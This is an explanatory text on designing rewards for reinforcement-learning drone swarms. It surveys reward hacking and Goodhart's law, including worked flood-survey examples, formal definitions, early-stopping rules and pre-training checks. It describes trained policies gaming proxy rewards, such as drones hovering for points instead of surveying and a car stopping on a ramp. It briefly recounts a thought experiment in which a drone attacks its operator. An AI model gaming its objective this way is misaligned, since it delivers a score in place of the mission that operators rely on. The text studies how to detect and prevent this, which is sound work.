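The new proxy is the reward the designer attaches to each phrase. If a flood operator tells the swarm to keep people safe, the drones will follow the reward attached to those words. Suppose it is a penalty for flying below 30 m. A drone could then hover at 31 m over a crowd without penalty, but would lose points for descending below 30 m over empty water to photograph a submerged car. The operator may also trust the swarm more because it appears to understand the instruction.

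### Rewards learned from people

Software can also infer a reward from examples of good flying, but many reward functions fit the same examples, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. Every good flood flight begins with 200 seconds of flying towards the zone, and a reward for closeness fits that part as well as a reward for delivered pictures does.

The inferred reward can even encourage the wrong behavior. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recovered rewards from demonstrations for groups of 5 to 20 simulated agents. In a task where the agents had to meet, the reward recovered by an existing method encouraged an agent on the right of the group to accelerate further right. The paper's method, which uses the symmetry between agents, recovered a reward for slowing down. This comparison covers only one agent at one randomly chosen moment.

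Comparing two flights is easier for most people than demonstrating a good one. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, used such comparisons to teach a single drone to fly repeated vertical loops. An annotator watched pairs of 1.25-second simulated clips and chose the better clip in each pair. Five small networks learned to predict a reward consistent with those choices, and the drone's policy trained on their output. Collecting 1,000 usable labels and training the policy took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The policy then flew the loops on a real 220 g drone.

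The annotator had also written a reward for the same manoeuvre by hand. Excluding ties, this reward matched the annotator's preferences in 561 of 924 comparisons, or 60.7%, where chance would give about 50%. Merk and colleagues conclude that hand-written rewards miss qualities such as smoothness and timing. That is probably part of the explanation, but their method chose many pairs on which the five networks disagreed, and those may have been hard for a person to judge too. With only one annotator, it is also unclear how much of the mismatch is ordinary inconsistency in that person's judgments.

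This method's proxy is how a short clip looks to a viewer. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator can see a drone's path but not its energy use, and that the judgement depends on the viewing angle. In a 1.25-second clip, a flood drone flying at 10 m/s covers 12.5 m, and nobody could tell from that whether its pictures will arrive or its battery will last. To encourage exploration, training also gives the drone a temporary bonus wherever the five networks disagree, so it gains points for behaviour that the annotator has not clearly endorsed.

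### Rewards written by language models

Wang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4, write the rewards for their radio drones. The model received a description of the task and parts of the simulator's code, and wrote three candidate rewards. A program discarded candidates that did not run, then tested the others on recorded flights. To pass, a candidate had to give every good flight a higher return than every poor one. The researchers trained a policy on each surviving candidate and sent the results back to the model, which revised the rewards over three more rounds.

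In the first round, the test caught a candidate reward that gave a failed flight a higher return than a successful one. Another candidate failed the test in the next round. Without feedback from this test, the finished system achieved 5.36 bits per second per hertz instead of 6.58. An older method for having a language model write rewards achieved 3.73, and a hand-written reward achieved 3.08. The hand-written reward had only three terms, and a fairer comparison would have let an engineer revise it after each round of training too.

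The model's best reward introduces several new proxies. It gives each drone credit for a share of the radio service, based on its signal strength and power, and reduces that credit when the drone misses its position. It also penalises interference. The measure used to choose the winner is also a proxy for success in a relay mission, because it averages over users. Six boat crews receiving 11 bits per second per hertz and four receiving nothing would average 6.6, slightly more than the best policy achieved.

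A language model may also add a proximity term to the reward, though this kind of swarm already relies on proximity too heavily. In *Large Language Model-enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Low-Altitude Economy Networking* (2025), a drone collects data from terminals on the ground. The manual reward depended on energy use and a penalty factor, and the language model added a term for the drone's position. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) uses the same formula and explains that the new term measures closeness to the centre of the terminals. The policy trained with this term used up to 6.8% less energy than one trained on the manual reward. However, if the terminals were in two villages 2 km apart, the term would reward the drone for hovering over the fields between them.

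*Prompt Informed Reinforcement Learning for Visual Coverage Path Planning* (2025) bases part of a drone's reward on how closely it follows the position and camera settings that GPT-3.5 suggests at every step. The weight on this agreement varies between 0.2 and 0.6 from one training flight to the next, while the weight on newly covered area varies between 0.5 and 1.5. The paper keeps the first range low so that coverage remains the most important goal. But the ranges overlap, and if the weights are drawn independently, agreement has the larger weight in about one training flight in 80.

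### How much the reward matters in practice

These faults arguably matter less in the field than in a simulator, because an operator can divide the mission into tasks and leave the learned policy only the job of flying to a point without hitting anything. A reward for distance and collisions suits that job reasonably well. The system in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) accepts 13 spoken commands, including survey and abort. It rejects any command that is unclear or that the drone cannot carry out in its current state, such as landing when it is not flying.

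Language models can do some of the dividing. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns one written instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones, and its swarm located the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) also uses a language model to carry out a written goal by sending commands to the drones. The model's instructions include keeping a safe distance between drones, so this moves some of the intent from the reward into text that the model might not follow correctly.

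A person can also approve or reject what the swarm proposes, as the commanders did with the pickup trucks. In 2023, a US Air Force colonel told a widely repeated story about a drone that attacked the operator who was withholding its permission to strike, but this was a thought experiment that nobody ran.

The case for a small role assumes that orders keep arriving. Corbett, in his Modern War Institute article, assumes instead that jamming will cut the link. He notes that the autonomous drones now in service follow a rigid plan and cannot change their tasks without human input. A learned policy that loses contact can likewise draw only on its training, its observations and whatever instructions people loaded before launch.

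In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), a language model commands four drones, and each order expires after six steps. A drone whose order has expired holds its position until it receives a new one, so the whole fleet stalls if the commander takes too long. On one of the three tasks, the success rate was high only when the commander kept issuing orders, not when it gave each drone a single order at take-off.

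Research on guiding swarms during training does not yet fill this gap. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller et al., 2024), a review from the US Army Research Laboratory, found that methods for training several agents typically optimise a score defined in advance or learn from demonstrations given at the start. It lists human guidance of large groups and teamwork under unreliable communications as open problems.

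How much the reward matters therefore depends largely on how long the swarm must fly without new orders. If the flood operator sends a new destination every ten seconds, the learned policy only has to handle the next 100 m. If the link fails at launch, the policy and its preloaded instructions have to cover every row of the table of omitted intent. A rule for lost contact helps, but it has to fit the mission. For example, holding position suits a relay drone that the others depend on, but not a drone that still has pictures to deliver.

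## What more training does to an imperfect score

Longer training normally raises a swarm's score, but if the score is only a proxy for the mission, the mission result may rise with it for a while and then fall. This matters for a swarm that may lose contact, because it has to rely on its training, and training it for longer is the obvious way to try to make it more reliable.

Suppose an engineer trains the eight flood drones on distance alone, at 1 point per metre per second, and saves three policies during training. Under the first, the drones stay near the launch point. Under the second, they send pictures while flying around the zone in the five circles described earlier. Under the third, they hover 5 m from the centre. The table ignores any pictures they take on the way in.

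| Policy | Average score per drone | Share of the zone delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Stays near the launch point | −1,800,000 | 0% |
| Circles the zone | −240,000 | 100% |
| Hovers near the centre | −204,000 | 2% |

The score and the mission measure both rise from the first policy to the second. From the second to the third, the score rises by another 36,000 points while the mission measure collapses. That gain is only about 2% of the total improvement in score, so on a plot of score against training time, the collapse would look like a small final improvement.

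Half-trained policies differ mainly in whether the drones reach the zone, and reaching it increases both the score and the number of pictures. Once every policy gets the drones there, the policies differ in how the drones spend their time over the flood, and a higher score can then mean fewer pictures. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar mechanism in language models. Strong optimization pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to build its evaluator, and superficial signs of quality dominate the scores of those outputs.

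### When a score is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair of rewards is hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

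In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one return and lowers the other. For the flood, let $J_1$ be the distance score and $J_2$ the share of the zone delivered. Switching from circling ($\pi$) to hovering ($\pi'$) raises $J_1$ from −240,000 to −204,000 and lowers $J_2$ from 100% to 2%, so $J_1$ and $J_2$ are a hackable pair. One such disagreement is enough, even though the two measures agree on every other comparison in the table.

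Leaving something out of a reward does not always create such a disagreement. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. If the reward omits only the kitchen, switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the reward while lowering the true value. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much. Roughly, omissions are safe in this example if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room the reward counts.

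That safety disappears when policies can act at random. Suppose the third flood policy is replaced by drones that hover on the survey circles and send what they see, which is 8% of the zone. They tie with the circling drones on distance, so no two of the three policies meet the definition of hackability. A fourth policy surveys nine times out of ten and otherwise stays at the launch point. On average it scores −396,000 and delivers 90%. The hovering drones score higher, at −240,000, but deliver only 8%, so adding the fourth policy makes the pair of rewards hackable.

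Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This remains true when only policies with a high proxy score are considered. For any finite set of policies, however, some less trivial unhackable pair exists.

Almost every usable proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, and an engineer can't tell from the label alone whether training will move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative. They chose it because nobody can reliably predict which policies a learning algorithm will pass through.

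### When agents became more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each proxy and then measured the true reward, which training had not used.

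To make the policies more capable, they mainly used larger neural networks, with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters. They also tried longer training in the Atari game, finer control in traffic and more infection testing in the epidemic.

For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable, typically while the proxy reward rose. In four of those five, the fall was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the clearest example, a self-driving car joins a highway. The true reward depends on commute time, but the proxy uses average speed. Smaller networks merged the car, which slowed traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because most vehicles were already on the highway and no longer had to slow for the merge, but the stopped car never finished its commute. Extrapolating from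 the smaller networks would not have predicted this drop in true reward.

Pan and colleagues sort the flaws into three kinds, all of which occur in drone rewards. A reward can have the wrong weights, such as a collision penalty so small that a few metres of distance reward offset it. It can use a poor substitute for the goal, such as measuring distance when the goal is to take pictures. Or its scope can be too narrow, as when a collision count omits crashes into the ground.

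Checking whether the proxy correlates with the true reward would not have caught most of these failures. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation over 30 simulated runs, both for policies less than 1% of the way through training and for the highest-scoring ones. Training lowered the correlation, but it usually stayed high even where the true reward fell. Only one traffic proxy had a negative correlation.

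Pan and colleagues built these nine proxies to be flawed, so the figure of five in nine is not an estimate of how often proxies fail in general. Only the Riverraid test varied the length of training. Its true reward was for surviving while moving smoothly, and its proxy penalised jerky movement too little. Both rewards rose at first, but further training then raised the proxy reward and lowered the true one. The count of five includes neither Atari proxy, probably because it is based mainly on network size, so it may leave out harm that appears only with longer training.

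### Stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and drew pairs of reward functions at random. One reward in each pair served as the true one, and blends of the two served as proxies at various distances from it. As optimization became stronger, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Stronger optimization here meant a less random policy, which is not quite the same as more training.

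Their explanation is geometric. A policy can be represented as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction through it. Training on the proxy first moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face, it has to change direction and move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

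In the flood, the drones reach such a face once they fly to the zone as fast as they can. After that, they can improve the distance score only by spending less time in the outer parts of the zone and more at its centre.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping before the true reward can fall. It requires an angle $\theta$ that is at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops at the first step where

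$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

Here $J_1$ is the proxy return and $\eta^{\pi}$ is the list of frequencies for policy $\pi$, so the left side is the proxy return gained per unit of change in behaviour. On the right, $\lVert M R_1 \rVert$ is the size of the proxy reward after removing any part that does not affect how policies rank.

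The flood example shows why the left side falls. Moving one second of a drone's time from the launch point to a circle of 60 m radius gains 1,940 points. Moving one second from that circle to 5 m from the centre changes the frequencies by the same amount but gains only 55 points, about a thirty-fifth as many. With a suitable $\theta$, training would stop between the two changes.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops training as soon as any reward within the angle $\theta$ could start to fall.

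The guarantee depends on $\theta$, and if the engineer sets it too low, the result can be as bad as ordinary training. Karwowski and colleagues also assume that each further change in behaviour brings a smaller proxy gain than the last. If that assumption fails, training may stop at a poor point, but the guarantee against a fall still holds.

The main obstacle for a swarm is estimating the frequencies. If the reward is for new pictures, the state has to record which ground the drones have already photographed. A zone divided into 100 patches has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible records, before counting the drones' positions. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the frequencies from sample runs, but warn that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. Their experiments used an exact planning method in small environments, not neural networks.

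*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) helps explain why some proxies survive strong optimization by comparing the extremes of the true goal with the extremes of the proxy's error. If the goal has the heavier tail, so that very large values are more common in the goal than in the error, choosing ever higher proxy scores remains useful. As the error's tail becomes heavier, stronger optimization first becomes useless and then harmful. A swarm cannot photograph more than 100% of a flood, so once the survey is complete, any further rise in the score is error.

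### Staying close to a policy that works

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a less demanding definition. It starts from a base policy, which represents the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward. The proxy $\tilde R$ must correlate with the true reward $R$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\left(\frac{\tilde R - \tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\right)\left(\frac{R - m}{\sigma}\right)\right] = r > 0$$

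Here $\tilde m$ and $m$ are the average rewards under the base policy, with standard deviations $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, that is, when $J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$.

In the flood example, the base policy is a hand-written planner that flies each drone to the edge of the zone in 190 seconds and then surveys for 40. Each second of surveying earns a true reward of 1, and each second of travel earns 0. Over those 230 seconds, closeness to the centre has a correlation of about 0.6 with the true reward, so it qualifies as a proxy. Drones trained on closeness hover and deliver a survey of 2% of the zone. They are reward hacking because the planner delivers all of it. A trained swarm that beat a weak planner would not be reward hacking, even if it was imperfect.

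The correlation misleads because the planner hardly ever hovers over ground it has already photographed. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise policies for spending time where the base policy rarely goes. Training maximises

$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\Vert\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the share of time a policy spends on each combination of state and action. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the two policies' shares differ, and grows quickly when a policy spends a lot of time where the base policy spends little.

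In the flood example, $\lambda$ is about 500. Suppose a drone copies the planner's outward flight but then hovers for 30 seconds over the centre, where the planner spends one second. Its distance score improves by an average of about 9 points per second over the 230 seconds, but the penalty is about 970, so the drone does better by surveying as the planner does.

Comparing only the policies' actions would be weaker, because a drone that turns inward slightly more than the planner at every step ends up over the centre without ever taking a very unusual action.

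The table gives the median true reward in four of the five tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. Higher is better, and the units differ between tasks.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
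| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented the collapse each time, though in the epidemic task it improved only slightly on the base policy. In the glucose task, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin, whereas Pan and colleagues had used cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. The designer decides which of the two is the true reward, and no experiment can settle that choice.

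Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward from the base policy to the trained one. If the bound is above zero, the trained policy is better, but they can't guarantee that training will find such a policy. The proof doesn't cover behaviour that the base policy never shows.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original version of the method trained too little the second neural network that estimates the divergence, so some policies still visited states that the base policy never reached. They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the true reward, which an engineer may not have.

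Their alternative trains the policy for the worst reward that still has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy. In five benchmark tasks, this gave better worst-case returns than the earlier method. However, the engineer must choose $r$, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to find its best value. They chose values between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the task.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition of hackability and proves that, under the paper's assumptions, a reward corrected with feedback is no longer hackable in this sense.

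### What is known for drones

Researchers have to record both the proxy reward and mission performance throughout training to see them diverge. *Better Call Reward* (2026) does this kind of tracking for a language model trained on legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so the extra training made the model neither measurably better nor worse on the true reward.

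A limited search found no drone study that plots the training reward against a separate measure of mission performance over a whole training run. Such plots may exist, especially for other kinds of robot teams, which the search did not cover.

Some drone papers show the reward over training but measure success only at the end, so their results cannot show whether an earlier policy did better. *SafeSwarm* (2025), on landing among obstacles, reports a 95% landing success rate from 30 simulated trials held after training. *AttentionSwarm* (2025) does much the same for drone racing.

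*Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team* (2026) compares training methods across 24 combinations of task and team size, using the reward the swarms earn when deployed. This can expose poor learning. With one method, teams of 18 drones crashed so often during training that they became too cautious in one task. But if the reward omits the mission, this comparison doesn't measure how well the swarms accomplish it.

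Other papers track task success directly during training. *A Hierarchical Dynamically Weighting Deep Reinforcement Learning Method for Multi-UAV Multi-Task Coordination* (2026) reports the share of imaging and communication work that simulated drones complete. After 240 training episodes, its method passed the required 80% for imaging and 98% for communication. The paper compares this method with others but doesn't compare reward with mission success.

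Li and Li also tracked success during training, and under their individual reward it was still high near the end. Chandra and Ng report that the wildfire drones' success dropped early and then recovered, which they attribute to exploration and to learning the penalty for flying into fire. Stopping training at the first drop would have been a mistake. Neither result suggests that longer training harmed the mission, but both rewards included terms for the work itself, so the results are weak evidence about a reward based only on distance and collisions.

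Researchers could run the missing experiment on the flood mission. They would train eight simulated drones with a reward based on distance and collisions, saving the policy at 20 points from the first hour to well after the reward appears to level off. They would then fly each saved policy on 200 test flights with new wind and starting positions, recording the reward, the share of the zone delivered and the number of low passes over people. Only these tests would need a model of the camera and radio. At 100 control steps per second, the tests would take 2.9 billion steps, or about 13 hours at the speed of Batra and colleagues' simulator, not counting the time needed to run the camera and radio models.

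The researchers would also need to run the hand-written planner through the same tests as the base policy, and to train a second swarm for just as long, rewarded for delivered pictures, with distance used only as a shaping potential. If the first swarm's reward kept rising while its coverage fell below the planner's, and the second swarm's coverage did not fall, the reward would be the likely cause of the drop. If the first swarm's reward and coverage fell together, the training would be the more likely cause.

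At least ten training runs per swarm would help separate a real decline from chance. The researchers should plot each run separately, because averaging would make sudden collapses at different times look like a gradual decline.

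## Checking the reward function before training

Training and testing twenty swarms is expensive, but an engineer can find the worst faults in a reward with a page of arithmetic before training a policy. The engineer describes a few possible flights, calculates what each would score, and checks whether the higher-scoring flights are the ones the operator would prefer.

### Eight checks from self-driving research

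*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight checks of this kind and applies them to 19 publications on training self-driving cars. Thirteen of the publications clearly used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. For ten of the 19, the team tried to establish every detail of the reward, which usually meant writing to the researchers. Only one of those ten had thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step.

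Suppose an engineer gives each flood drone this reward once a second:

$$r_t = 0.1\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + z_t - 20\,c_t - \sum_j \max\left(1 - \frac{\ell_j}{2},\, 0\right)$$

The first term adds 0.1 points for each metre the drone moves towards the centre and subtracts 0.1 points for each metre it moves away. The variable $z_t$ is 1 when the drone is within 100 m of the centre and 0 otherwise, and $c_t$ is 1 when the drone crashes, which ends its flight. The last term is a separation penalty that begins when another drone is less than 2 m away. Scoring stops at minute 15, and training uses a discount factor of 0.999. Each term resembles one in a published drone reward.

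The table shows the eight checks applied to this reward. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning to look more closely.

| Check | Sign of failure | Flood reward | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of behaving as well as for results | Fails: progress, time in the zone and separation are all ways of flying | Pay for delivered pictures, and keep guidance in a separate function |
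| Preference order | It ranks two flights differently from the people concerned | Fails: a crash outscores a full survey | Correct the terms responsible and score the flights again |
| Risk tolerance | It accepts more risk than people would | Fails: setting out beats staying home even if a crash halfway is certain | Work out the crash penalty from the risk the operator accepts |
| Learnable loopholes | Policies learn an unwanted habit that the reward encourages | Fails: a drone gains 850 points by lingering after its last picture | Stop paying for time in the zone |
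| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no term | Fails: pictures, people below and battery charge are all absent | Add terms or separate limits |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Fails: progress and time in the zone both pay for closeness | Remove the overlap |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward until the policy looked right | Warning: nothing justifies the weights | Use trial and error only on the shaping |
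| Incomplete description | The formula, ending conditions, discount factor or time step is missing | Passes | None |

The 13 shaped rewards encouraged habits such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or keeping to one lane. These habits are often good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

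They also distinguish outcomes that matter in themselves from behaviour that only helps achieve them. Giving up some of one outcome for more of another can be worthwhile. An operator might reasonably accept a few missing pictures to save battery charge, because both matter. No operator would give up pictures just to have a drone 10 m closer to the centre, so closeness belongs in the shaping reward.

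Engineers usually find loopholes by watching trained policies. To confirm one, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the score of the unwanted flight with that of a version changed only enough to remove the bad habit. An engineer who suspects a habit can do this on paper before training. For example, a flood drone that finishes its pictures over the centre and stays until minute 15 scores 910 points, while one that heads home as soon as it finishes scores 60.

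### Ranking flights by hand

Comparing preference orders is the most powerful way Knox knows to find misalignment. If everyone concerned agrees that one flight is better than another, the reward function should give the better flight the higher return.

Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. An example from Knox's slides shows how easily this can happen. A car earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing, so it finishes with 3 points, while the parked car has 0.

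The flood mission needs at least four flights. In each flight, all eight drones behave similarly, so scoring one drone is enough. The batteries last 20 minutes, and the scores are undiscounted, as in the car study.

In the full survey, each drone flies to the centre, photographs its share of the zone in 40 seconds, sends the pictures and goes home. In the cluster, the drones hover 5 m from the centre until minute 15 and deliver pictures of 2% of the zone. The idle drones never take off. In the crash, each drone hits a power line after 1 km. The table lists the flights from best to worst, as the operator ranks them.

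| Flight | Progress | Time in zone | Crash penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full survey | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Cluster | 200 | 710 | 0 | 910 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash | 100 | 0 | −20 | 80 |

The cluster scores highest under this reward, followed by the crash, the full survey and idling. The crash scores higher than the survey because the surveying drones lose all their progress points on the way home, while a crashed drone keeps its 100.

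Raising the crash penalty above 100 would correctly rank the crash last. But the cluster would still outscore the survey by 850 points, whatever the penalty, because neither flight includes a crash. That gap comes from the terms for progress and time in the zone, so those are the terms to replace.

A mismatch proves the reward has a flaw, but how serious the flaw is depends on how strongly people prefer one flight to the other. The check works best on pairs of flights that everyone would rank the same way. The coordinator, the boat crews and the people on the rooftops may disagree about whether a fast, incomplete survey is better than a slow, complete one, but they would all rather have a drone on the ground than in a power line.

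Some comparisons involve averages over many flights. Knox and colleagues describe one car that always stops halfway and another that completes half its trips and doesn't start the rest. A reward for progress scores them equally on average, but the researchers would much rather commute in the second. In the flood, drones that always stop 1 km out would average 100 progress points without photographing anything, the same average as drones that reach the centre on half their flights and stay home on the others.

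### How many crashes a reward accepts

Even a reward that ranks success above idling and idling above a crash can accept far too much risk. To find out how much, the engineer compares the safe option with a gamble between the other two:

$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1 - p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

$G$ is the return of a flight, and $p$ is the chance of success at which idling and setting out have the same expected return. If the actual chance is higher than $p$, setting out has the higher expected return.

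In *Parallel Distributional Prioritized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Kolling, Kich and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated drone with a reward of 200 for reaching its goal and −20 for a collision. They don't state the reward for other steps, but their test results imply that it was zero. A policy that reached every goal averaged 200.00 with no variation. Another reached 50.5% of its goals and averaged 101.01, which is what the arrivals alone would give.

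With zero for idling, the calculation is

$$0 = 200p - 20(1 - p), \qquad p = \frac{20}{220} = \frac{1}{11}$$

Flying and idling therefore tie when 10 flights in 11 crash. If the crash rate is even slightly lower, the reward favours flying.

Knox and colleagues convert such figures into the distance travelled per crash, assuming that each crash happens halfway. Ten crashes for every success means six-tenths of a route per crash, or 1.2 km on the way to the flood. None of the nine car rewards they examined required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American's. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as they estimate such drivers do and still score as acceptable.

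A small crash penalty may still be useful in training. Crashes do no damage in a simulator, and a large penalty can teach an unskilled policy never to move, as happened to the simulated robots at Delft. Knox and colleagues say the true reward should contain the penalty people want. Training can start with a smaller one and raise it to the true value as the policy improves. A small penalty is harmful if it stays in place until training ends, or if someone uses a score calculated with it to decide whether a policy is safe enough to fly.

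For the flood, suppose a drone's full share of the pictures is worth 100 points, and the operator would keep a drone on the ground if its chance of being lost were above 1%. At exactly 1%, the expected gain is 99 points, so the crash penalty must be 99/0.01, or 9,900. The engineer can now write a repaired reward:

$$r_t = 100\,n_t - 9{,}900\,c_t$$

Here $n_t$ is the area of new ground shown in the pictures that the coordinator receives from this drone in that second, divided by the drone's share of the zone, which is one eighth. Pictures that arrive after minute 15 do not count. The term $c_t$ is 1 if the drone is lost for any reason, including an empty battery, and scoring continues until every drone has landed or crashed. A separate potential function based on distance can guide the drones to the zone. The separation penalty can help early in training and then fade to zero. The ban on low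 flight over people is a constraint rather than a term in the formula, so no number of pictures can offset a violation.

The full survey now scores 100, the cluster averages 2, idling scores 0 and the crash scores −9,900, which matches the operator's ranking. The reward still gives a drone no incentive to return promptly, as long as it returns.

Some training code limits every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. Knox calls this clipping, and it is a practical problem for large penalties. In his example, a collision subtracts 1,000,000 points and reaching the destination adds 1, so clipping to that range would make the penalty and the reward equal in size.

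Another way to set the weights is to express every outcome in money, which Knox and colleagues propose for cars. Some prices already exist. For instance, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. An agency could easily price a lost drone, but somebody would still have to decide how much a picture of a flooded street is worth.

### Slips in the formula

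Scoring a single step can expose an error that careful reading misses. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2018), in *Navigating Assistance System for Quadcopter with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated quadcopter to fly round obstacles in a street. They print the reward as

$$R = D_{\text{now}} - D_{\text{last}} - 50 \cdot \textit{Collision}$$

and define $D_{\text{now}}$ as the distance to the goal after the drone's action and $D_{\text{last}}$ as the distance before it. A drone that moves 1 m closer therefore scores −1, and one that moves 1 m away scores +1.

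The sign may well be a misprint, since the text states that moving closer earns a positive reward. The results don't show which sign the code used. After 500 training flights, the quadcopter collided in 14% of test flights, but a separate hand-written function also turned it towards the goal, so it could have made progress even with the wrong sign.

The reward manual by Sun and colleagues mistakenly takes the absolute value of progress and omits the minus sign on the obstacle term. An engineer can catch errors like these by scoring one step towards the goal, one step away from it and one step towards an obstacle. The test should cover both the code and the formula, because either can be wrong.

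### Designing by trial and error

Most designers look for faults by training a policy, watching it and adjusting the reward. All eight of the self-driving teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward.

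One danger is that the reward will suit only the algorithm and settings used in the trials. Booth and colleagues studied this in a simulated 4 by 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The learning software, or agent, should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

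Booth and colleagues compared thousands of reward functions under different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. Some did very well under one setting and badly under another, and the rankings from different settings were largely uncorrelated.

Thirty experts then chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for the same task, which took place in a world of only 16 squares. Of the experts, 68% produced a reward that suited their own choice of algorithm or settings too closely. In 53% of cases, the reward failed to express the task, meaning the best possible policy under it differed significantly from what the expert wanted.

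Booth and colleagues trace some of these failures to misunderstanding what a reward is. The experts tended to treat it as a rating of how good each situation is, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Being hungry but not thirsty seems to deserve a fairly high reward, because the agent has to drink before it can eat. But if that reward is at least as high as the rewards for having eaten, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. Awarding a point for each second in the flooded zone reflects the same misunderstanding.

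Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for two purposes. A designer may tune a separate shaping function this way, since shaping is part of the learning method and doesn't change the task. A designer may also change the true reward after a trial reveals something about the task. For example, if an early swarm sends its pictures in an order the boat crews can't use, the engineer has learned that order matters and should add it to the reward.

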